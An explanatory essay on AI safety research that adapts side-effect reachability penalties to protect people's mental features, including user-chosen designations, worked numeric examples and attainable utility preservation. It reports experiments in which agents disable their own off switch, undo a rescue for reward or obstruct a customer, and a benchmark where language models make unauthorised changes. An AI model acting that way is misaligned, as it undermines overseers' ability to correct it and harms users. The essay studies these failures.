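# Letting people choose which of their own mental features an AI must keep reachable

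## How reachability penalties work and why a mind needs a coarser description

A reachability penalty is a deduction from an artificial intelligence (AI) system's reward for making states of the world harder to reach. The idea comes from research on side effects, which are damage an AI does to things its goal doesn't cover, and experiments have tested it with objects such as vases and boxes. An AI that talks with people also changes their minds, sometimes permanently. A similar penalty could in principle discourage it from cutting people off from values, commitments or memories they would want to be able to return to, but somebody would first have to list which mental features count.

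One proposal is to let each person state which of their mental features to protect and how heavily each counts. This statement is called a designation, and the features it names are protected features. The main alternatives either let someone else choose the features or protect the ways in which minds change instead of particular features. Researchers have published the reachability penalty and tested it in toy settings, but no published system or experiment appears to combine it with a designation. The extension of the penalty to minds is put together from published parts.

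### The side-effects problem

An AI with a single goal has no reason to care about anything the goal leaves out. In the standard example, a robot has to carry a box across a room, and the shortest path runs through a vase. The designer could add rules about vases and lamps, but could never list everything the robot should avoid damaging.

Language models have the same problem as the toy robots. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 language models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. The models made changes that the user had not authorised in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that met the user's goal. Much of this came from deliberately ambiguous requests, where the benchmark counts any change made before a clarifying question as a violation. On clear requests, the rate among successful runs was 4.1%.

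That benchmark measures permission, not reversibility. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, sort an agent's tools by whether a user can correct the result later. They class sending emails, along with deletions and payments, as something nobody can take back. An email only adds a message to the mailbox, but its effect on the minds of people who have read it can't be undone.

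### The relative reachability penalty

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, looked for a penalty that would need no list of forbidden effects. It had to discourage a robot from breaking a vase that it could walk around, but still let a cooking robot break eggs for an omelette. At every step, their AI receives the reward for its task minus β times a penalty *d*, where β sets how heavily the penalty counts. β should be large enough that saving a second isn't worth the penalty for breaking the vase, but small enough that making the omelette is still worth the penalty for breaking the eggs.

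The penalty rests on a score for how easily one state can be got to from another:

$$R(x;y)=\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{\,N_\pi(x;y)}\right]$$

Here *x* is the starting state and *y* is the target state. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions, and *N* is the number of steps π takes to get from *x* to *y*. The discount factor γ<sub>r</sub> is a number above 0 and at most 1, 𝔼 is the average over chance events, and the maximum is over the available policies. With γ<sub>r</sub> at 0.99, a state ten steps away scores about 0.90 and a state a hundred steps away about 0.37. An unreachable state scores 0, and the current state scores 1. Setting γ<sub>r</sub> to 1 gives undiscounted reachability, which ignores delay and measures only the probability of ever reaching the target.

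The simplest penalty would ask whether the AI can still get back to some reference state. Such a penalty hits its maximum at the first irreversible act, so breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one. Krakovna (2018), in *AI Safety*, a plain-language account of the work, calls the result a "what the hell effect". Relative reachability looks at every state instead:

$$d(s_t;s'_t)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\max\big(R(s'_t;s)-R(s_t;s),\,0\big)$$

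The current state is *s*<sub>t</sub>. The AI's effects are measured against a baseline state *s′*<sub>t</sub>, usually the state that would have resulted if the AI had done nothing. *S* is the set of all states, and |*S*| is their number. For each state *s*, the formula subtracts its reachability from the current state from its reachability from the baseline. A positive difference is a loss. The maximum with 0 counts gains as zero, so opening ten new possibilities does not offset closing an old one. The penalty is the average of the results over all states.

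Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a room with two vases, which has four possible states: both intact, only the first broken, only the second broken, and both broken. The AI's goal is to do nothing, but it breaks the first vase. All four states were reachable from the baseline, where both vases were intact. Now only the current state and the one with both vases broken are reachable. The AI has lost access to two of the four states, so the penalty is 1/2. By the same calculation, the penalty for breaking both vases is 3/4.

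The choice of baseline matters as much as the formula. If the baseline is the state in which the AI started, the formula penalizes the AI for every irreversible change, whoever caused it, so the AI has a reason to stop other people from acting. In a test with a sushi conveyor belt, agents with this baseline took a dish off the belt before a hungry customer could eat it. Comparing with a world in which the AI had done nothing since the beginning fixed that problem but created another. An agent whose task was to rescue a vase from a belt collected its reward and then put the vase back to break, because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing.

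The paper uses the stepwise inaction baseline, which is the state that would have resulted if the AI had taken all its earlier actions but done nothing in place of the latest one. Because some effects are delayed, the calculation also runs the actual state and the baseline forward with the AI idle and compares what stays reachable along the way. If the AI puts a vase on the belt and the vase breaks two steps later, the breakage counts toward the penalty.

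### Grid-world tests and later work

The tests took place in grid worlds, small boards on which an agent moves one square at a time. In the Box environment, a box blocks the way to the goal, and the agent can push it but not pull it. On the shortest path, the agent pushes the box down into a corner and can't move it out again. On a slightly longer path, the agent pushes the box to the right and can still move it afterward. The agent earned 50 points for reaching the goal and lost one point per move.

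Neither path allows a return to the exact starting position, since the agent ends up on the far side of the box. An agent penalized only for making the baseline state unreachable therefore received the maximum penalty either way and took the short path. The relative reachability penalty was larger for pushing the box into the corner, because that ruled out every state with the box anywhere else, so the agent took the longer path. On a scale where 0 is the unsafe path and 1 is the safe one, relative reachability scored close to 1 and the simpler penalty scored 0 under all three baselines, averaged over 20 repetitions.

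The paper presents this as a proof of concept. The experimenters tuned β by searching for the value that did best on a hidden score of what the designer truly wanted, which nobody can do with a real person. In a further test with the plain inaction baseline, agents under the rule that gains count as zero disabled their own off switch. Agents penalized for any difference, up or down, left the switch alone, but such agents are also penalized for making things better.

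Two years later the group changed its mind about the baseline. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that opens the front door to go to the store. Once the door is open, under the stepwise baseline, the open door counts as normal, and so does the wind that will come in and knock over a vase, so the agent has no reason to shut the door. A baseline that runs from the start of the episode, when the door was closed, gives the agent a reason to shut it. Victoria Krakovna said in 2021 on AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research, that she no longer favoured the stepwise baseline and that every existing candidate had some drawback.

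The 2020 paper also gave a reason for the formula. Side effects matter because people may later want to do other things in the same place. An agent rewarded for keeping those future tasks possible has the same incentives as one under relative reachability, provided each action has only one possible outcome. The paper left open how to keep such an agent from interfering with others when outcomes depend on chance. The exact method also scaled poorly, running out of memory on a puzzle with three boxes and three coins. A neural-network approximation cut the side effects there from three per episode to about one.

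*Low impact agency* (2023), a review, groups relative reachability with attainable utility preservation, which tracks an agent's ability to earn various rewards instead of its ability to reach states. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) found the early results promising for some kinds of side effect, but said important problems remained unsolved. None of the grid worlds contains a person whose mind can change, and the customer at the sushi belt only eats.

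### Why exact mental states are the wrong target

Suppose the state in the formula is the complete condition of a person's mind. Every experience leaves a trace in it. After a conversation, she remembers it, or forgets it but still finds one of its phrases faintly familiar. Nothing will restore the exact condition she was in before.

The penalty compares the states she can reach after the AI speaks with the baseline, the states she could have reached if it had said nothing. It doesn't count the loss of that earlier condition, since she would have moved on from it either way. But if the AI had said nothing, she could have reached a great many exact future states, all without any trace of that remark at that moment. Once it has spoken, she can reach none of them. The AI is penalized for the loss of them all, and the penalty is as large for a greeting as for a lie that ends her marriage. If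 β is large, the AI never speaks. If β is small, it speaks, but the penalty gives it no reason to prefer the greeting to the lie. This is the same fault that relative reachability was meant to fix, in which breaking a hundred vases drew the same penalty as breaking one.

A milder version of this arises with ordinary objects. On AXRP, host Daniel Filan pointed out that no one could return all the air molecules in a room to their old positions. Krakovna answered that the description of states should be as coarse as possible while still including differences that matter to what humans value. If people care whether a vase is red or green, the description has to include colour, but it can leave out the molecules. A description that treated all states as one would make every penalty zero, so there would be no penalty for indoctrinating someone.

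### State abstraction

A state abstraction is a function φ that gives each detailed state *s* a coarse description φ(*s*) based only on chosen features. Detailed states with the same description count as the same abstract state. A person can therefore return to an abstract state by reaching any detailed state that fits its description, however many new memories she has.

An appendix to the 2018 paper by Krakovna and colleagues provides most of what this requires. It defines a version of reachability for large environments that gives credit for reaching states similar to the target, with similarity measured by a distance. If the distance is zero between any two mental states that agree on the protected features and infinite otherwise, the result is reachability over an abstraction, provided that a person who has returned to a state matching the description can stay in such a state. A graded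 distance would give partial credit for coming close, which may suit minds better because someone who returns to an old conviction often holds it with less certainty than before.

The formula's maximum does need changing, because it runs over the AI's own policies. A conviction that the AI has destroyed would still count as reachable if the AI could argue the person back into it. For a mind, the score should presumably measure what the person can reach by her own efforts. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (2024) offers a precedent, since it rewards an AI according to which options other agents can still take up once the AI has finished.

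Take a woman who has a religious faith and has not yet read a certain detective novel. Describe her mind by two features, whether she has the faith and whether she knows who did it. That makes four abstract states. Assume that she could lose the faith or learn the ending on her own, and that she could reverse neither change afterwards. The case then has the same structure as the room with two vases. An AI might blurt out the ending, or it might talk her out of her faith. With undiscounted reachability and every abstract state counting equally, the penalty depends on which features the abstraction keeps:

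| Features kept | AI reveals the ending | AI talks her out of her faith |
|---|---|---|
| Faith and ending | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Faith only | 0 | 1/2 |
| Ending only | 1/2 | 0 |

The events are the same in every row, but the second row leaves out the spoiled novel and the third leaves out the lost faith. Even the first row looks wrong, since it gives the same penalty for losing a faith as for learning a plot twist. Weights would help. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to states that people care more about, but leave this to future work. If the abstraction scores each feature separately and she gives 0.9 to her faith and 0.1 to the novel, the penalties become 0.45 for the faith and 0.05 for the novel.

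The choice of baseline still matters here. If the AI compared her with the person she was on the day they met, it would have a reason to hide books that might shake her faith, much as the grid-world agent took away the sushi. An inaction baseline instead compares her with the woman she would be if she had never spoken to the AI, which leaves her free to lose her faith on her own. But after years of daily use, that woman is remote and largely imaginary, and Krakovna raised the same worry on AXRP about any agent that acts continuously. No choice of features will cover every harm, either. Krakovna noted that people may care about effects that leave all their future options intact. A humiliation that a person gets over completely would be one.

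Faith and plot twists are simple cases, but many of the features that people would want to protect are attitudes towards themselves. A meta-preference is a preference about which preferences to have, such as wanting to be more generous. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, stress that meta-preferences are important for understanding how AI systems alter what people want. An identity preference is a preference about what one is or does, rather than how the world is. For example, someone may want to be honest themselves, and not be satisfied with a more honest world in which they are dishonest. A penalty on lost reachability can keep such attitudes within reach, but it cannot bring people any closer to being who they want to be. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) notes that the states of mind people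 aspire to may not be reachable in practice.

Krakovna's rule of thumb, to keep whatever matters to what humans value, gives less guidance for minds than for household objects such as vases. A vase's features are separate from its owner's values, but a mind's features include the person's values, so an AI that changes those values also changes the standard for deciding which features mattered. Krakovna hoped that a household robot would learn suitable features while doing tasks for people, and that designers could then define the penalty over those features. Such a robot might well learn that its owner prefers green vases to red ones. Whether it should also decide which row of the table applies to her faith is a separate question, and the formula works equally well whether the developer or the owner picks the row.

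## The case for letting each person choose what is protected

The simplest argument for letting each person choose which of their mental features are protected is that only human preferences can settle the question. Physics describes the changes an AI has made to the world, but it has no bearing on which of them anyone would want to undo.

### A bucket of water

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, made this point about ordinary objects in *Reversible changes* (2019). He imagined a robot that has to cross a shallow pool. A bucket of water stands in front of the pool, and its balance of salts differs slightly from the pool's. The robot's fastest route is to run straight through, kicking the bucket into the pool.

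Whether the robot can undo this depends on what people care about. Armstrong gave the water three possible histories. If it is plain water, people want roughly a bucketful, and the robot can dip the bucket and fill it again. If someone had carefully balanced its salts for an industrial process, people want that exact balance, and restoring it takes a lot of difficult work. If it came from the last bath that a much-loved husband took before he died, people want the same molecules, and nothing will bring them back.

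The robot can't always avoid the bucket just to be safe. Nearly every action permanently closes off some possibility, and for almost any action, some imaginable set of preferences would make that loss a disaster. A robot that avoided all such losses would never move. It has to kick the bucket when nobody minds and there is something to gain, and Armstrong concluded that only human preferences determine when that is.

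Some readers tried to do without the preferences. Michael Cohen suggested that attainable utility preservation, which tracks rewards instead of states, would already penalize spilling an expensive salt mixture more than a cheap one, because an agent pursuing any goal that needed the mixture would have to make it again. Donald Hobson proposed looking at later consequences. If the wrong salts would blow up a nuclear reactor, the future with the spill differs from the future without it in ways that any good physical description would include.

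Both proposals deal well with the industrial water but do nothing for the widow, because no machine depends on her bathwater and running another bath would cost almost nothing. Much of what people would want to protect in their own minds is like the bathwater. An AI that judged by usefulness would give a woman's mental arithmetic much higher priority than her memory of her grandmother's kitchen.

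Alex Turner, who developed attainable utility preservation, rejected this framing. In his view, an impact penalty is meant to stop an AI from taking power away from people, and a robot using his method would walk round the bucket. AI taking power may be the more urgent problem, but it is a different one, because a chatbot can talk someone out of her faith without gaining any power over her.

Arbital's *Low impact*, an article from a website that explained ideas in AI alignment, describes the opposite hope, that "have fewer side effects" has a simple core that an AI could learn from a manageable amount of training. The article warns that a list of important variables would be complicated and would leave out whatever the AI later became able to affect. The bucket is a reason to doubt that the core is so simple. But the warning about lists is fair, and it applies to designations too, because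 nobody can list a feature of their mind that they have never imagined losing. A small default weight on everything unlisted would help, if it were small enough not to penalize every greeting.

Krakovna and Armstrong largely agreed on how much an AI needs to know about human preferences. In a reply to Armstrong's post, Krakovna wrote that impact penalties can use these preferences as long as they need less of them than general value learning, which means teaching an AI everything that people want. Armstrong answered that such methods need "some but not all" of human preferences, since people with very different values can agree on what counts as low impact. A designation supplies about this much information. For example, a woman who asks an AI to protect her faith hasn't told it what her faith requires or how to run an economy.

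### How people differ

Armstrong's last remark could also support the opposite policy. If people with different values agree on what counts as low impact, a designer could write one list of features for everybody, and that list might be good enough for objects like vases and buckets.

A common list works less well for minds. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) divides preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. In the research it reviews, people across cultures organise their values around a small set of shared dimensions, such as security, achievement and benevolence. The identity layer consists of longer-term commitments to acting in line with who a person takes themselves to be. A common list could therefore include benevolence, but a nun and a trade unionist who are equally benevolent would dread losing quite different things.

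A designer could instead put everyone's features on the list. With a hundred features weighted equally, the complete loss of any one of them would add at most 0.01 to the penalty. The nun's vocation would get the same protection as any interest she had in trade unions. As the list grew, the AI would come closer to protecting exact mental states, and a greeting would be penalized as heavily as a lie.

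People with the same mental feature also differ over whether they want to keep it. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, give the example of someone who enjoys a film but wishes they didn't, which they call a guilty pleasure. Another viewer may enjoy the same film and be glad to. If a recommender system, the software that picks what a user sees next, gradually removed both viewers' taste for such films, the first would be rid of a taste they didn't want, while the second would lose one they were glad to have. Their viewing histories may be identical, so an AI that inferred protected features from behaviour alone could not tell them apart.

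Ashton and Franklin conclude that only a user's meta-preferences, the preferences they have about their own preferences, can separate welcome changes from unwelcome ones. One of the two dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them, because he feels he is missing out. A system that froze his tastes to protect them would keep him disliking mushrooms against his wishes. A designation avoids this because he can leave that dislike off his list.

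### Identity preferences and meta-preferences

Armstrong's 2019 research agenda offers a more technical reason for treating these features with care. The agenda is a plan for an AI to combine one person's scattered and conflicting preferences into a utility function, a formula that scores every outcome by how good it is according to those preferences. Armstrong explained it on the Future of Life Institute podcast *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019). By default, his AI would combine preferences about the world differently from identity preferences.

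The AI would add up the preferences about the world, so a large gain on one could make up for a loss on another. A donor who wants less malaria and less hunger may be content for all her money to go to malaria if it does more good there. Armstrong thinks identity preferences are more fragile, and he wanted to combine them so that the person doesn't lose too much on any one of them. A man who wants to be a good father and a good violinist would not be content to give up the violin, even if he improved enough as a father to raise the total.

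Armstrong's suggestion for identity preferences was a "smoothmin", or smooth minimum. A plain minimum would judge the man's life only by whichever preference is doing worst. A smooth minimum is an average that leans towards the lowest scores without ignoring the others. Armstrong meant it for combining preferences, but it carries over easily to reachability:

$$m=\frac{\sum_i r_i\,e^{-k r_i}}{\sum_i e^{-k r_i}}$$

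Here *r*<sub>i</sub> is the reachability of feature *i*, and *k* sets how heavily the average weights the lowest scores. A person might have five protected features, each with a reachability of 0.9. One plan would lower all five to 0.78, and another would lower only one of them, to 0.3. The plain average falls by 0.12 under both plans. With *k* at 10, the smooth minimum falls by 0.12 under the first plan and by about 0.59 under the second. The larger figure seems to reflect the person's loss better if the damaged feature is their religion.

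Armstrong didn't insist on the formula. In *Relative exchange rate between preferences*, he wrote that the ideal is to copy how people actually trade off their preferences, instead of deciding this in advance. To find out, the AI has to imagine the person in situations far from their own, with some preferences much better satisfied than now and others much worse. People may have no settled view about such situations. But if the right exchange rate is the person's own, it makes sense to give them a say in how their preferences are weighted.

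Meta-preferences give the person further influence. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* summarises the procedure as sorting preferences by level and combining them from the top down, updating the method after each level. If a woman wants to be more generous, that wish increases the weight of her generous preferences and reduces the weight of her stingy ones. The weights change by degrees, so a vague wish need not outweigh a strong lower-level attachment. Armstrong also let strong meta-preferences override his defaults, so a person who really was content to trade the violin for fatherhood could do so.

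Under Armstrong's agenda, the AI would mostly work out people's preferences itself, by identifying the mental models in which they judge one outcome better than another, instead of relying on them to designate what it must protect. Armstrong also warned that people's statements about what they want can be wrong. Yet even in his scheme, a person's view of which preferences ought to count can overrule the designer's. A designation lets people express that view directly.

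### Turning a designation into a penalty

A working system would have to learn from each person which features to protect and how to weight them, link each feature to something measurable, estimate how reachable each one is, and penalize the AI for the weighted loss of reachability. No published system appears to do all four.

People could designate what they want protected without answering a questionnaire about their entire character. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) compared ways for a system to learn what a user wants by asking questions. One method chose questions to reduce regret, the most a user could lose because the system had misjudged their wishes. It asked nothing about most situations and up to eight questions about a few high-impact ones. Regret fell almost to nothing even though much about the user's wishes remained unknown.

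Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018) came closer to letting people designate what is protected, although their agent deals with its surroundings, not with minds. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) describes their method. The agent first looks for a plan that changes none of the features of its environment that it is unsure it may alter. If there is no such plan, it asks a person which features it may change and then plans again. An AI could ask about a faith or a memory in the same way when a plan puts that feature at risk.

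People might also want to try out a designation before adopting it. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) recommends keeping alternative goals in branches separate from the running system, so that users can explore in simulation where each goal would lead and reject them all if they like. A user could then see which of last month's suggestions an AI would have withheld under different weights. The paper also warns that the choice of alternatives can influence people. Kanwal and Tran describe eliciting preferences as an intervention in how they form, and Armstrong has proposed safeguards against an AI that steers the answers.

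Linking a designation to something measurable is harder. "My faith" could mean a belief in God, a habit of weekly worship or a sense of belonging, and an AI might keep one of these reachable while closing off the others. A recall test could serve as a rough measure of a memory, and listening habits as a rough measure of musical taste. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that even preferences fail to capture the full meaning of human values, and a number derived from listening habits captures less than preferences do.

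The system could at least show people its conclusions. Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender tell users what it has inferred they like, such as musicals from the 1970s, so they can confirm or correct it. An AI could likewise show a woman the signs it is using to track her faith. This would let her catch crude mistakes, though she might miss subtler ones.

Estimating reachability requires a model of how people change. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, trained one on records of users' past interactions. In simulated experiments, it was effective at estimating users' preferences and predicting how they would respond to new recommenders. A reachability penalty needs more than this, because a model may correctly predict that someone will drift away from jazz without being able to predict whether he could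 come back to it. The model would also need data about people who had tried to recover an old taste or belief, including those who failed.

Carroll and colleagues also penalized their recommenders for shifts outside a region they called safe, which could be defined by how users would change without the system's interference. Their penalty is for moving people away from where they would have been. A reachability penalty is for making it harder to get back. With a designation, the AI would score each plan as follows:

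$$\text{score}=V-\beta\sum_i w_i\max\big(r_i^{\text{baseline}}-r_i^{\text{plan}},\,0\big)$$

*V* is the plan's value for the AI's task, and *w*<sub>i</sub> is the weight the person gives to feature *i*. The weights add up to 1. Each *r*<sub>i</sub> is now the reachability of a state of mind that has feature *i*, either on the baseline or after the plan.

Instead of relying on a stated list, an AI could learn the penalty from people's reactions. Saisubramanian and colleagues did this for physical side effects, using feedback such as approving or correcting an agent's actions. They also allowed for differences in what users tolerate. Someone might accept a little dirt on a rug if avoiding the rug would take the robot ten times as long. But their method assumes that side effects appear immediately after an action, as dirt on a rug does. A taste for jazz can fade over a year, and by then the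 person giving the feedback has changed too. A list made at the start at least records what the person wanted before the AI began to affect them.

### Ana and Ben

Suppose an AI tutor plans a year of intensive study for a professional exam. The plan is worth 0.25, doing nothing is worth 0, and β is 1, so the plan goes ahead if its penalty is below 0.25. Studying would take up the evenings the student now spends on worship and music. The tutor estimates that reachability would fall from 0.9 to 0.6 for the student's religious commitment, fall from 0.9 to 0.3 for a musical taste, and stay at 0.9 for a childhood memory. The losses are therefore 0.3, 0.6 and 0.

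Ana and Ben are considering the course, and the estimates are the same for each. They have both designated the memory, but Ana has also designated the commitment, and Ben the taste.

| | Commitment | Taste | Memory | Penalty | Does the plan go ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.30 | No |
| Ana's weights | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.18 | Yes |
| Ben's weights | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.36 | No |

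Ana's penalty is 0.6 × 0.3, and Ben's is 0.6 × 0.6. The memory adds nothing in either case because the plan doesn't affect it. A developer who applied equal weights to everyone would deny Ana a course that is worth taking by her own standards, mainly to protect a taste in music that she doesn't mind losing.

The tutor would not need a full designation to reach these decisions. Once Ben gives his musical taste a weight above about 0.42, the penalty exceeds 0.25 whatever else he says. Meta-preferences could also change the outcome. Suppose Ben thinks he cares too much about music, and this cuts the weight of his taste to a third of what it was. After rescaling, the taste has a weight of 1/3 and the memory 2/3. The penalty falls to 0.20, so the plan goes ahead.

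The value of β matters as much as the weights. The designations lead to different decisions only if β is between about 0.69 and 1.39. Below that range the plan goes ahead for both students, and above it for neither. A developer who controls β could make the designations irrelevant without changing any weights. In her reply to Armstrong, Krakovna used β for how much the bucket matters compared with the robot's goal, and separate weights on particular states for how much its contents matter in themselves. For a designation to affect the decision, the person probably needs some control over both.

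*Personalized Constitutionally-Aligned Agentic Superego* (Watson, Amer and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype with a control of this sort. Users select sets of rules, such as a vegan lifestyle or Jewish dietary law, and choose on a scale from 1 to 5 how strictly an AI must follow each set. A supervising agent checks the AI's plans before it acts. The system reduced scores on benchmarks of harmful behaviour by up to 98.3%. This is evidence that the supervising agent can stop harmful actions, but it doesn't establish that the scale gave people what they wanted. The rules also cover only what the AI does, not what happens to the user's mind.

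### Reachable by whom?

The scores of 0.6 and 0.3 depend not only on the students but also on who is trying to reach the state, which in the published formula is the AI. Hobson took the same approach to the bucket, and called an action reversible if the robot could roughly undo it within the following hour. This is reasonable for a box in a corner, because nobody has lost much if the robot can pull it out.

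The same measure, applied to Ana and Ben, would give a sufficiently persuasive tutor a penalty of zero, whatever features the two had designated. The better the AI is at changing people, the less the penalty restrains it. The formula also doesn't require the AI to use this ability to change anyone back.

Measuring how hard it is to go back still requires deciding for whom. An essay from the effective altruism movement, *Hard to reverse decisions destroy option value*, defines the reversibility of a decision as the inverse of the direct cost of going back. Going back might take the AI a single conversation and take Ben ten years of practice. The score has to be based on how hard going back is for Ben if it is to protect him.

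Counting only the person's own efforts would close this loophole. Those efforts would sensibly include help the person could find without the AI, from friends, teachers or a congregation, since few people keep up a religion or a language alone.

A second difficulty is that someone may be able to return but not want to. The formula measures only what people could achieve if they tried. Suppose a year of study leaves Ana thinking that religion is childish. The church is still open and her old friends would welcome her back, so her score is 0.6 whether she longs to return or would never consider it.

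One response is to multiply each score by the chance that the person would try. Suppose this chance is 1 for both people on the baseline. After the course, it is 0.2 for Ana's commitment and 0.9 for Ben's taste, because Ben still misses his music. The score for Ana's commitment then falls from 0.9 to 0.12, and the score for Ben's taste falls from 0.9 to 0.27.

| What the score counts | Ana's penalty | Ben's penalty |
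|---|---|---|
| The AI's power to restore the feature | 0 | 0 |
| What the person could do if they tried | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| What the person could do and probably would | 0.47 | 0.38 |

On the last measure, the tutor rejects the plan for both students, and Ana's penalty is now the larger, although neither student has changed a weight. But this measure is flawed too. If Ana asks the tutor hard questions about her faith, gets honest answers and stops believing, the penalty is as large as if the tutor had deceived her, even though she may not want to return.

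Memories fit the second row of the table best. A man who can no longer recall his mother's voice may badly want to, so his ability needs measuring. Letters and recordings may help him. An AI could also invent a convincing memory, but this would not count as a return, because he valued remembering something that happened. The main exception is a memory he has forgotten ever having, which he won't try to recover.

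Values are almost the reverse, because people judge whether to return to an old value by the values they have now. Someone who has stopped caring about animals can still read the books and visit the farms that once moved her, but she no longer sees any reason to. A score based only on her ability to return would miss most of the loss.

Commitments can fail in either way. A man who has stopped going to church out of laziness may still wish he went, in which case the obstacles are practical. Some practical obstacles may lie outside a person's mind. A former monk, for example, can return to his monastery only if it will readmit him. But if the first man no longer believes there is anyone to pray to, he has lost his commitment in the same way a person can lose a value.

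Meta-preferences help with some of these cases. Ashton and Franklin, drawing on work by the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, say that meta-preferences tend to be more stable than ordinary preferences, although an experience such as chronic illness can change them. Ben may lose his ear for jazz and still wish he enjoyed it. The penalty could safely measure ability in his case, since his wish to return is likely to survive. Ana's case is harder because the course may remove both her faith and her wish to have it. A designation could specify which measure to use for each feature, but Ana would then have to predict how she would feel about her faith after losing it.

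### Trivial and cruel designations

People who are allowed to choose which of their mental features are protected may choose badly. One person might give most of the weight to a football team, and another might protect his hatred of his neighbours.

Outsiders are poor judges of what is trivial. To anyone but the widow, her husband's bathwater is just dirty water. Fixing a designation's total weight also means that a frivolous choice leaves less protection for the other features a person has chosen. If Ana moved half of her weight to a brand of tea, her religious commitment would be left with 0.3, and the penalty for the tutor's plan would drop from 0.18 to 0.09. Without a fixed total, she could put a weight of a hundred on the tea and prevent the AI from doing almost anything that might affect it.

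Cruelty is a more serious objection, because it harms other people. For the man who hates his neighbours, the penalty only discourages the AI from putting his hatred permanently out of reach. The AI doesn't have to agree with him, feed the hatred or help him act on it. It can argue with him and incur little penalty as long as he can still go back to hating his neighbours. His friends and family can try to change his mind as much as they like.

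He can't designate anything in his neighbours' minds, either. Armstrong observes in *Combining individual preference utility functions* that many preferences concern what other people do or experience, such as the wish to spread a religion or a culture. A designation excludes these preferences by definition, so a father can ask an AI to protect his own faith but not his daughter's.

A commenter on *A theory of human values*, a post about Armstrong's approach, feared that using each person's meta-preferences to determine their final values would lock those values in before anyone understood how to settle such questions. The commenter was less concerned about someone like the philosopher William MacAskill. A reachability penalty is less final, because it keeps a state of mind available without making anyone stay in it, but it protects only what is on the list. If a bigot lists his hatred but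 not his capacity for doubt, the penalty gives an AI no reason to keep that capacity reachable.

An AI could cure the man's hatred so thoroughly that he would never find his way back to it. The designation counts against such a cure, and his neighbours might reasonably object to the designation. Watson and colleagues' system suggests a partial answer, since it applies a "universal ethical floor" whatever rules the user selects. A similar floor could give no weight to features that threaten other people. Armstrong's argument allows for this, because it requires some human preferences but doesn't require all of them to come from the person whose mind is affected. But whoever wrote the floor would be deciding which parts of other people's minds an AI may close off for good.

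## The case for protected features that the person does not choose

A universal floor makes one decision for people and leaves the rest to them. Under other proposals, people would make none of these decisions, because the AI would preserve options in general, infer which features matter from what people do, or follow a list that designers or lawmakers have written for everyone.

The main reason not to ask people is that the wording of a question can change the answer. Kanwal and Tran review decades of research on this. In experiments by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people favoured a medical treatment more when they heard its survival rate than when they heard its death rate, although the odds were identical. People's preferences also seem to change depending on whether they choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. If Ana's tutor asked her what defines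 her, it would choose the wording, and its study plan would go through more easily if she left her faith off the list. Not asking her would remove the tutor's chance to influence her answer.

### Preserving options in general

Attainable utility preservation doesn't require asking people any questions. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, assumed that designers will sometimes give an AI the wrong goal and correct it later. By then the AI may have broken equipment that the right goal requires. Nobody knows the right goal in advance, so the AI should stay able to pursue a wide range of goals, in the hope that the right one will still be achievable.

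The designer gives the AI *n* auxiliary goals, which it never has to carry out. Its reward for taking action *a* in state *s* is then

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|}{\sum_{i=1}^{n}Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

*R* is the reward for the AI's actual task, and ∅ means doing nothing. *Q*<sub>i</sub>(*s*,*a*) is the total reward the AI could expect on auxiliary goal *i* if it took action *a* now and did its best at that goal from then on. The numerator adds up the changes in what the AI could achieve. The denominator is what it could achieve after doing nothing, which keeps the penalty on a similar scale in different environments. λ serves the same purpose as β in relative reachability.

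Gains count as much as losses, which discourages the AI from disabling its off switch.

The 2019 experiments used five grid worlds, each with one possible side effect. An agent could wedge a crate in a corner, bump into a pacing human, disable its off switch, rescue a vase and then put it back on the belt, or block a pallet on its way to someone. The auxiliary goals were 30 random assignments of reward to states, and nobody had designed them to discourage these side effects. An agent with a perfect model of its world avoided all five. Relative reachability failed with the off switch and the vase, although Turner and colleagues expected it to pass every test if it used the stepwise baseline and counted gains. A version of their own agent that learned without a model also disabled the switch.

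In the crate world, five random goals were enough. The paper attributes this to the way abilities tend to rise and fall together. A crate stuck in a corner gets in the way of many goals, so even a small random sample is likely to include some of them.

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tried the idea in SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states in which patterns of living cells grow and die by fixed rules. The agents earned rewards for building grey patterns or removing red cells. The reward did not depend on the green patterns, and the experimenters measured side effects by how much the agents damaged them. This time they used a single auxiliary goal, taken from a neural network that had learned to compress the screen into one number.

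On the easiest building task, the agent caused 28% of the side effects that the same learning algorithm caused without a penalty. On a more crowded building task, it caused 63% and earned less reward. On the removal task, it avoided only about a quarter of the side effects. On a building task with random disturbances, it caused 39% of the side effects and earned 11% more reward. Unexpectedly, four or eight auxiliary goals worked less well than one. When λ was too high, the agent stopped moving.

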